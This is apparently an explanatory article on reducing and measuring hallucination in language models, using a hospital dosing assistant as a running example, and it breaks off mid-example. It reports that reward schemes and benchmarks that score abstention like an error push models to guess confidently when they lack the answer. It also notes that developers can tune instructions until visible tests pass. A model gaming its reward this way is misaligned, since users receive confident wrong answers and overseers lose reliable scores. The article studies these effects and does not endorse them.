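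With standard DPO, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had a hallucination rate of 8.0%. Swapping labels alone reduced it to 3.6%, adding the margin alone reduced it to 3.2%, and doing both reduced it to 0.8%. The margin can help without label swapping because, when a false answer is still marked as preferred, the formula adds 100 to m instead of subtracting it, so the loss is close to zero and the pair has almost no effect on training.

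Not every model improved, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent. The rate for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, though standard DPO raised it more. The rate for Gemma-2-9B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini also both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a tuned model could have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Two checks reduce this concern. The judge's scores correlated with human ones at 0.8 on a sample, and on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

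A judge that relies on its own parametric knowledge is a bigger obstacle for a hospital. Chaduvula and colleagues say their labels concern broadly accepted world knowledge and do not explicitly cover medical or legal correctness, or facts that change over time. GPT-4o-mini could not tell which of two ceilings for velmoracin was right, so it could not identify the pairs to swap.

### Rewarding the model's own correct answers

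John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more general argument for reinforcement learning in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. In supervised fine-tuning, if an example answer states a fact that the model doesn't know, the model learns to make things up. If the answer is "I don't know" but the model does know, it learns to withhold what it knows. The writer of the examples can't avoid both mistakes, because nobody can see which facts a particular model has stored.

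Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by rewarding or penalising the model for its own attempts. When the model lacks a fact, most of its confident attempts are wrong, and training discourages them. Schulman assumed that a model has some internal signal of its own uncertainty, and that training can connect this signal to phrases such as "I don't know". Confidence ranking was useful in the Llama experiments, which is evidence for such a signal. Another experiment gives some support to his complaint about imitation. When Chaduvula and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on factually correct example answers alone, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 50.0% to 39.3%, though they suspect that it had learned to add unnecessary detail.

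In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to a question with a known answer. A grader compares each one with the known answer and assigns it a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. The abstention and the wrong answers are below that average by the same amount, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as making up an answer. If a wrong answer instead scores −1 and an abstention still scores 0, the average drops to −0.375. The abstention is now above average, so training makes abstaining more likely. On another question, the same model might give six right answers, one wrong one and one abstention.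 The average under the new scoring is then 0.625, so training makes abstaining less likely on that question, without anyone having to label which of the two facts the model knew.

In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this three-valued reward on four sets of factual questions. They reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward.

### When it pays to answer

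The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost k points and an abstention earn 0. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so the model should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold for answering is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. A model that is 60% sure of 500 mg should answer when the penalty is 1, because it expects to gain 0.2 points, and abstain when the penalty is 9, because it would expect to lose 3 points by answering. To choose the penalty k, a hospital would have to decide how many useful answers offset one wrong dose. If abstaining also loses c points, to account for the phone call to a colleague, the threshold falls to (k − c)/(1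 + k), which is 80% instead of 90% when k is 9 and c is 1.

When the penalty k for a wrong answer is zero, the confidence threshold is zero too, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues base the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* on this observation. They reviewed widely used benchmarks and found that nearly all give one point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. A model that admits ignorance will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, which gives developers who compete on these benchmarks a reason to build models that guess. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty in the instructions of existing tests, so that the model has the information to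 determine how confident it must be to answer.

The argument explains an incentive to guess, but it does not show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from that incentive. The effect is easier to see in the training of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Much of this training rewards only a correct final answer to a mathematical or programming problem, so declining to answer never earns a reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao gave models mathematical problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard training could reduce the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to decline them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

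OpenAI's figures for its reasoning model o3, also from 2025, show a similar pattern on factual questions. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the earlier model o1 answered 47% correctly and 16% wrongly, while o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly. The share with neither a right nor a wrong answer fell from 37% to 8%. o3 was more accurate by the usual measure, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it scores 26 against o1's 31. Both models had reasoning training, and OpenAI did not establish what caused the change.

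### How current models score

The widely followed benchmark *AA-Omniscience* penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it for Artificial Analysis because most benchmarks reward guessing, which they believe reinforces overconfidence during the later stages of training. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and that the best scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

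A year later the leading score is 67, on a harder version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models answer the remaining 3,000 without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest reasoning setting, answering 79% of the questions correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%.

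The benchmark's hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

For Fable 5.2 this is 12/21, or about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) understandably misreads this as the rate at which the model hallucinates on factual questions. Voss also places the model among those with at least 45% of answers correct. If so, at most 2.3% of all its answers were wrong.

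Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives fuller figures for Carbon at its high setting, with 58% correct and a hallucination rate of 11%. It also covers Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the table below, "about" marks values derived from the published figures. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
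|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 | about 4% |

The percentage correct measures how much a model knows about the subjects in the test, while the hallucination rate measures what it does when it doesn't produce the right answer. Changes in the hallucination rate can be misleading. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all ones it now leaves unanswered, its rate would rise from 57% to 60% with no new errors. The rate can also be low in a model that knows little. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

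The last column comes closer than either of these figures to showing how far a pharmacist can trust an answer on the screen. When Fable 5.2 gives a definite answer to a question like those in the test, it is wrong about one time in eight, and Carbon about one time in fourteen. But Carbon fails to give a full answer about four times as often as Fable 5.2.

Which model is better depends on k, the penalty for a wrong answer. At k = 1, the benchmark's own setting, Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 13 points. The two draw level when k is a little under 3. At k = 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, the order of the three models is reversed: Argon would score about 29, Carbon about 17 and Fable 5.2 about −29. A model might well abstain more often if its instructions announced the heavier penalty, so a stricter test could give different scores. Still, someone building a dosing assistant should decide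 how heavily to penalize errors before choosing a model from the leaderboard.

The comparison can't establish what training produced the differences. A developer can also change how often a model abstains by changing its instructions, so the scores don't show that Google rewards abstention more than Anthropic does. They do show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often when it lacks the answer, and that another can answer fewer correctly and make far fewer errors.

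Closed-book knowledge still matters to a builder who plans to add search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software). A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Similarly, a model that doesn't know "CrCl" will search the hospital's documents for the wrong thing. An overall score is also a poor guide to a model's knowledge of law or health, because different models did best in the two subjects in the 2025 results.

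### Facts the reward cannot reach

All these methods need something to check an answer against. For public and stable facts, Wikipedia or a set of questions with known answers is enough. For the velmoracin ceiling, the developer would need the hospital's protocol, and few hospitals will share theirs with the company that trains the model. If one did, what the model learned would still be out of date when the protocol was next revised, as with the pharmacists' comparisons.

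The training can still help without the protocol. If it includes many questions about the internal rules of particular institutions, the model will usually get them wrong and may learn to abstain on all such questions. It would then reply that it doesn't know the hospital's current limit. This is much better than inventing a figure, but the pharmacist still has to look up the dose.

Facts that have changed are harder to handle, because the model may have no basis for lower confidence in its old answer. Suppose public references also gave 1,000 mg as the limit for velmoracin until 2026, and the model's training ended before they changed. Every check during training would have confirmed the old figure. The model could then be 95% confident in it, and its record on such questions would justify that confidence. It would answer even under a penalty of 9. Raising the penalty to 99 would stop it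 from answering, but it would also stop it from answering about every other drug for which it was only 95% confident, including those whose limits had not changed. The model needs the current document to tell which limits have changed.

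## Writing a test for the domain before choosing a remedy

Before trying the obvious remedy of giving the model the current document, a hospital needs to know how often the assistant is wrong, on which kinds of question, and how much harm the errors could do. Otherwise it can't tell how much the document has helped. A few hundred well-chosen questions are enough for a first estimate, and pharmacists would do most of the writing.

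### Why published scores don't settle it

A published benchmark is cheaper than a new test, and a builder might reasonably hope that the model with the best factuality score will also be the best at dosing questions. The FACTS suite, a set of tests from Google, gives reason for doubt, because it scores the same models separately on different sources of knowledge. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts. The parametric part has 2,104 closed-book questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search part has 1,884 questions that often take several lookups, and every model gets the same search tool. In the grounding part, the model must answer from a supplied document and nothing else. The remaining part, on images, matters less here. These are the percentages of accurate answers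 in December 2025:

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus had almost the same overall score, 52.0 and 51.3, yet Claude was far better with a supplied document and o3 far better without one. GPT-5 and o3 were about equal closed-book, but GPT-5's grounding score was nearly twice as high. A low parametric score can also reflect caution, since GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of those questions. Newer versions don't improve evenly either. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on its predecessor in search and lost 5 in grounding.

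Developers have since replaced these models. By March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led two of the parts, with 85.6% on search and 78.9% on parametric questions, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can answer questions about velmoracin, because of how Google chose the questions. The parametric part contains only facts that are static or tied to a date. For the search part, three raters had to agree that an answer was unlikely to change in the next five years. These rules make sense for a benchmark that has to last, but they exclude a dose ceiling that the hospital changed this year. The people who wrote the grounding prompts were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, and the pharmacist's question needs both.

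### Collecting questions and writing answers

The best test questions are the ones people already ask. A hospital can take them from the pharmacy's phone log, messages to ward pharmacists and, once a pilot is running, the assistant's own records. It should keep the original wording, because a tidied version of "vel max dose crcl 24??" would not test whether the assistant copes with shorthand. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes the same approach in a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The researchers used the exact phrasing of common searches from Google's autocomplete.

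The test should deliberately include two kinds of question, because a random sample of the log may contain very few of them. The first is a question that can't be answered from the available information, such as the velmoracin ceiling for a patient whose record has no recent creatinine value. The model should say what is missing. The second is a question whose answer has changed. A pharmacist can find these by comparing the 2023 and 2026 protocols line by line, and the test should check whether the model gives the old limit. ISD, a think tank that also tested chatbots on election questions, chose its ten states partly because some had recently changed their rules.

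Next, two pharmacists separately write an answer to each question without seeing the assistant's reply. Each answer needs the same support as a grounded reply: the document, its version, the table row, and any patient data and calculation used. The pharmacists should also mark which facts a reply must contain. Cheng and colleagues did this for the image questions in FACTS, where a reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the listed facts, essential or not.

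One of their examples shows what goes wrong if every contradiction counts equally. A model described a mural of the alphabet and covered all four essential facts, but it put the artist's signature in white letters inside the painting when the name is in black below it. The reply failed. For a mural this hardly matters, and for a pharmacy it would put a wrong page number on a level with a double dose. The hospital therefore needs a scale of harm, and it should agree on the scale before anyone sees the results:

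- **Serious:** acting on the reply could injure the patient. This covers the 1,000 mg answer, and also a ceiling so low that it leaves an infection undertreated.
- **Moderate:** the reply costs time or delays treatment, but a pharmacist would normally notice the mistake before a dose reached the patient.
- **Minor:** the advice is right and a detail is wrong, such as the page number.

Abstentions go in their own column, split by whether the answer was available. In Gardner's figures, 32% of the replies to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A count of false statements alone would have missed this difference.

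When the two pharmacists disagree on a question, a public benchmark can drop it, as FACTS does for its search part. A hospital that did the same would lose some of the questions it most needs to get right. For instance, pharmacists don't all use the same body weight in the Cockcroft–Gault formula, and for a patient close to 30 mL per minute the choice can decide which ceiling applies. If the hospital has a rule, the answer should cite it. If it has none, the protocol has a gap, and either answer should count as correct until someone fills it.

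### Running it for the first time

The first run is closed-book. The model will probably do well on general pharmacology and badly on the hospital's own limits, which already shows much of what retrieval has to supply. The run also identifies questions that can't show an improvement from retrieval because the model answers them correctly without it. For the search part of FACTS, Google discarded questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. The hospital should keep such questions, since adding documents can make a right answer wrong, but it should report them separately. If the model correctly answers a question about a private document it should never have seen, either it made a lucky guess or the answer leaked.

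After that, the hospital runs the same questions again whenever something changes, such as the document collection, the model or an instruction. It should change one thing at a time where it can. It has to run the questions through the same screen, login and settings that pharmacists use, because the product may behave differently from the underlying model. For that reason, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools rather than their underlying models.

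Once the assistant is in use, a pharmacist should grade a random sample of live answers every week or month. User complaints are useful too, but they can't replace the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measures whether a new model makes any factual error in those conversations and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because earlier models failed in these conversations. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice. A hospital can use reported errors to check that old mistakes stay fixed, and the random sample to estimate how often new ones occur.

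### Checking an answer claim by claim

A reply from the assistant usually makes several claims, and a single mark for the whole reply hides which of them failed. The method that FActScore applies to biographies avoids this, and it works for a dosing reply too. Suppose the assistant writes: "Her creatinine clearance is about 24 mL per minute, so the reduced limit applies. Under the 2026 protocol, the maximum is 1,000 mg a day." The checker separates this into statements that make sense on their own, then compares each with the pharmacists' answer and its sources:

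| Claim | Check against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's clearance is about 24 mL per minute | Her record and the formula | True |
| The reduced limit applies to her | The 2026 protocol | True |
| The maximum is 1,000 mg a day | The 2026 protocol | False, serious |
| The 1,000 mg limit is in the 2026 protocol | The 2026 protocol | False, serious |

Half of the claims are true, but a score of 50% would hide the doubled dose. The list of claims and the worst grade on it are more useful. The checker should also compare the claims with any passages the assistant was given. If those came from the 2023 version, the 1,000 mg figure matched them and the search was at fault, but the false attribution to 2026 is still the model's error.

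Splitting a reply into claims can lose information. "The maximum is 500 mg unless the patient is on dialysis" becomes misleading if the checker drops the exception. A reply can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every claim in it is true, so the test needs the list of essential facts as well.

Grading 300 replies with five claims each by hand means 1,500 checks, and the hospital will want to repeat them after every change. Most teams therefore use a judge model, which receives the question, the experts' answer and the assistant's reply, and returns a verdict. Having the experts' answer makes the task much easier than grading from memory, as GPT-4o-mini did with the training data for F-DPO, but the judge still makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues averaged three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro on each parametric answer, and let it reply "unknown" when it could not tell whether an answer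 matched. Google's models led the table, so a Google judge might be suspected of favoring them, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers used a panel that added judges from OpenAI and xAI.

The same paper measured how often a judge disagreed with human annotators. On the image questions, the judge caught 78% of the cases where annotators found a contradiction and wrongly flagged about 18% of the cases where they found none. With such a judge, an assistant that never contradicted anything would appear to do so about 18% of the time. A hospital therefore has to measure its own judge's errors before using the judge's count, even though comparing two dose limits is easier than spotting contradictions in long descriptions of pictures, and judges have improved since 2025.

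### What 300 answers can show

Suppose the hospital draws 300 questions at random from its log, pharmacists grade the replies by hand, and they find 12 errors. The observed rate is 12/300, or 4%. Another 300 questions would have given a somewhat different figure. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

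Here p is 0.04, n is 300, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 4.6% and the margin is 2.3 points, so the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The assistant may be wrong as rarely as once in 43 answers or as often as once in 15. Four times as many questions with the same error rate would narrow the interval to 3.0% to 5.3%.

The uncertainty is proportionally larger for serious errors. If 3 of the 12 errors were serious, the rate of serious errors is 1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. Even finding no serious errors in 300 questions would not show that the assistant is safe. An assistant that makes a serious error in 1% of its answers, which is two a day at 200 questions a day, would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 300 without one.

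The interval assumes a random sample, and a test with extra hard questions is not one. Say that 200 of the questions came at random from ordinary traffic and produced 4 errors, while 100 were about limits that had changed and produced 8. The total is still 12 in 300. If only a tenth of real questions concern changed limits, the rate in use would be

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%

and not 4%. The hospital should report both groups, since the 8% is what tells it to look for outdated documents.

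Comparing two versions of the assistant on the same questions takes fewer questions than estimating either version's error rate precisely, because only replies that changed between right and wrong count. Suppose the old version made 12 errors and the new one makes 6, having fixed 8 and introduced 2. If the versions were equally good, a split of ten changes at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time. The halved error rate is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. A remedy that fixed 11 errors and introduced none would leave little doubt.

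A judge model adds a different kind of error, and more questions don't reduce it. Suppose it catches 90% of the errors, wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, and flags 10% of all answers. With t as the true error rate,

0.10 = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t)

t = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.059

The true error rate is about 5.9%. In a test of 300 answers, the judge flags 30, of which about 16 are real errors and 14 are good answers, and it misses about two errors. Although the judge correctly passes about 95% of good answers, almost half of its flags are false alarms because good answers far outnumber bad ones.

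The correction depends heavily on the 5% false-alarm rate. If the hospital estimated that rate from 100 good answers, five of which the judge flagged, its interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The true error rate would be close to 9% at the lower end, while at the upper end false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Sampling error in the 10% adds further uncertainty.

In a test this small, a pharmacist can read all 30 flagged answers and remove the false alarms. Dividing the 16 confirmed errors by 0.9, to account for those the judge missed, again gives an error rate of about 5.9%. The judge's 90% catch rate is harder to check because only about two errors are left among the 270 unflagged answers, so a spot check of 50 would most likely find none. The hospital can instead plant errors in correct replies, for example by changing the number 500 to 1,000, and count how many the judge catches.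 Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which tend to be plausible in more ways than a changed number, so the measured catch rate is probably an upper limit.

### HealthBench Professional and long answers

Several organisations have built tests of professional work that go well beyond short factual questions. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional covers the ways clinicians use a chatbot, and it shows how scores change when longer answers have more chances to earn points. According to the paper's abstract, as reposted by Wizwand, OpenAI chose the examples from 15,079 candidates. Examples that were difficult for its recent models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as in the pool, and about a third of the test's examples come from physicians deliberately trying to make a model fail. The best system at the time, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, scored higher than specialists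 who wrote answers with unlimited time and web access.

Physicians write the grading criteria for the HealthBench tests, and each one that a reply meets adds points. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with replies that averaged 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 = 68.2 − 3.5 = 64.7

Shorter replies gain points in the same proportion, and the rule isn't in the models' prompts. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. On the older HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points, GPT-5.5 led Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment. Afterwards Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5, because its replies were about a quarter shorter.

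This corrects for one of the biases that affect preference tuning, where longer replies win approval regardless of content. It doesn't measure false statements, so a long reply loses points even if it has no errors, and a short one that gives the wrong dose may gain some. A score of 64.7 also doesn't mean that 64.7% of the replies were correct. The original HealthBench also awards marks for things like communication and completeness, according to The Decoder, and the deliberately difficult examples pull scores down. A hospital could read the result as evidence that Astra handles clinical conversations better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.5, but the result doesn't show how often Astra gets one of the hospital's own dose limits wrong.

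OpenAI's account describes two problems that could also affect anyone running their own test. OpenAI revised Astra's published HealthBench values in September because it had misconfigured the first evaluation. It also believes the original HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, the level above which better models no longer score higher because the grading is inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency comes from disagreement among doctors. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI checked the original judge, GPT-4.1, the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That is a good result for the judge, but it also means that scores can't be used to settle questions on which doctors disagree.

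### Legal work with no partial credit

A pharmacist can't rely on a reply that contains nine correct statements and one wrong dose. The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), from the legal software company Harvey, applies a similar all-or-nothing standard to legal work. Harvey says each task supplies a closed set of documents, asks for a finished piece of work and comes with an expert rubric. In an example from LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB*, an agent reviews the contracts of a fictional software company that is up for sale at $458 million. The agent has to find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger and write a memo for the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine legal issues.

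Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the independent version of the benchmark, adds a check for invented content. It covers 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law and compares each piece of work with the task's documents. A material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor ones are recorded but not penalized. Three judge models from different companies grade every criterion, and the score is the average share of judges that mark every criterion as passed. In Harvey's own earlier studies, hallucinations were a main factor in which outputs lawyers preferred.

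| Model | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest setting | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium setting | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met more of the criteria than any other model near the top of the leaderboard, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task. It would have ranked first if the rubric had only given credit for required content. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, ranks thirteenth here. Closed-book knowledge is evidently a different matter from what a model adds to a legal memo, and a hospital that chose a model by its AA-Omniscience score could be badly surprised by how it does on this test.

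Scores are low partly because the rule is strict. An agent that passed each of 57 criteria 94.4% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in about 4% of attempts. Astra for Law does better, presumably because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks or because many rubrics are shorter. Most of its failed tasks contained no material hallucination, so they usually failed because of an omission or a mistake in the analysis.

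If the 120 tasks are treated as a simple random sample, the 20.8% score has a confidence interval of roughly 14% to 29%, so the lead over second place is not secure. Each practice area has only five tasks, so the results are even less informative for a firm that practises only tax law. The check also tests only faithfulness, so an answer that faithfully repeated an out-of-date contract in the file would pass.

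How a benchmark is run also affects its results. The original version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), used a single judge and had no hallucination check. Fable 5, an earlier Claude model, led with 14.2%. Artificial Analysis doesn't consider the two versions comparable, because the tasks and judges also changed. Vals AI, another evaluator, runs the benchmark with Harvey's own tools and warns that its results aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis' either.

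### A test on voting rules

The election test that Gardner describes is the closest published parallel to what a hospital needs. Registration deadlines and polling rules differ from state to state and change often, and wrong answers about them can do real harm. Her organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study, and Dewey Digital collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers also graded the answers by harm and found that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, so more than half of the wrong answers were unlikely to keep anyone from voting.

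Error rates varied widely between models. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Most of these errors were not failures of memory, since answers in the study averaged about ten citations each. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

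Anthropic disputed the study, which McQue (2026) covered for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange. Part of the research used Claude's API, the interface for programmers, and Anthropic said that some safeguards might not have been active there. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared API and website answers and found them similar. If so, the interface doesn't explain a rate of one in three, but the comparison was internal. States United's *AI and Elections* avoided the problem by testing an ordinary ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI in an account with a history of reading election-sceptic pages.

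A figure like 13.9% also depends on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a September study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without containing a false statement, so the two results need not conflict.

### Leaks and answers that go out of date

Questions that become public can end up in training data, and models then score well on them without having improved. Google keeps about half of the FACTS questions private for this reason. But on AA-Omniscience, scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, according to Artificial Analysis. A hospital's questions are unlikely to reach training data unless somebody posts them. It is more likely that developers will adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes the questions they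 can see. Setting aside a third of the test for someone else to run every few months would expose this.

The answers go out of date too. When the hospital next revises its protocol, the test will mark the new limit wrong and the old one right. If every answer is labeled with the version of the document it came from, software can list the questions that a revision affects, and a pharmacist can rewrite them the same day.

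The system may also change during the test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by October 20 ChatGPT was connected to official voting data from the nonprofit Democracy Works across the United States. An error rate measured earlier that month may no longer have applied by election day. Also on October 20, a polling firm, Wedgewood Polls, admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm's polls had already appeared in AI answers about 15 races. A checker who compared those answers with the cited polls a week earlier would have marked them correct.

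A test can find errors but can't correct them. Suppose the pharmacists discover that the assistant gives the 2023 limit in most of its answers about doses that have changed. It will keep doing so until someone gives it access to the 2026 protocol.

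## Building a system that retrieves documents and answers from them

The simplest way to give the assistant the 2026 protocol is to paste it into the prompt with every question. This works for one short document, but a hospital has hundreds. Pasting them all in would cost a lot and add mostly irrelevant text, so most systems search the collection first and give the model only the results. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates preparing the documents in advance from the steps that run for each question.

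### Choosing and dating the documents

The hospital first has to decide which documents the assistant may rely on. The approved dosing protocol belongs in the collection, and perhaps a national reference for drugs that the protocol doesn't cover. A ward's training slides from 2024 probably don't belong. A larger collection lets the assistant answer more questions, but each extra copy of a dose limit could be out of date.

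Each document needs a few labels that software can filter on: when it took effect, when another version replaced it, who issued it and who may read it. The search can then skip everything that is no longer in force. Without this filter, the search can rank the 2023 and 2026 protocols only by their wording, which is almost identical. Deleting the 2023 version is the safest choice for a dosing assistant. If a pharmacist needs the limit that applied in 2024 to investigate an incident, the hospital can instead keep the old version with an end date and exclude it from searches by default.

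Someone should also check the text that the software extracts from each file, because PDF extraction can scramble a table and put the 500 mg dose beside the wrong clearance range.

### Splitting documents into passages

The system searches passages instead of whole documents, because a forty-page protocol covers too many subjects to match any one question well. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but Tang and colleagues point out that it breaks texts off mid-thought. In a dosing table, it could separate the row "below 30 mL per minute: 500 mg" from the heading that names the drug.

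Some methods use a language model to find where one subject ends and the next begins, which requires an extra pass over the collection. Late chunking doesn't change where the text is split. It runs the whole document through the embedding model (described below) before dividing the result into passages, so each passage's vector reflects the text around it. A protocol already has headings, so the hospital can split at those, keep each table in one piece and write the drug, title and version at the top of every passage.

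In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) also tested adding a paper's title and abstract back to the paragraphs retrieved from it. Each question was about one of eleven research papers, identified only by an author's name or a few words of the title. With the title and abstract added, scores rose by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of five models and fell by 0.04 for the other. With 38 questions, each of these changes amounts to only a few answers, but adding a title to a passage takes almost no effort.

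More elaborate preparation is harder to justify. A developer can have a model write likely questions for each passage and index those too, or extract drugs and conditions into a graph of linked facts. Tang and colleagues argue that added questions are worthwhile when the documents are stable and people ask in predictable ways. A graph helps only if answering requires following its links. Most dosing questions can be answered from a row of a table, so a graph would probably add little.

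### Keyword search and embedding search

Two kinds of index are in common use. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, and BM25 is the usual formula for ranking them:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length/average length))

The sum runs over the words t in the question q, and f is how often t occurs in passage d. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b, often 0.75, reduces the scores of long passages. IDF gives rare words more weight. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain t.

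Suppose a pharmacist types "velmoracin weak kidneys", and the collection contains these two passages among 1,000:

- **Passage A:** "Velmoracin: with creatinine clearance below 30 mL per minute, give at most 500 mg a day."
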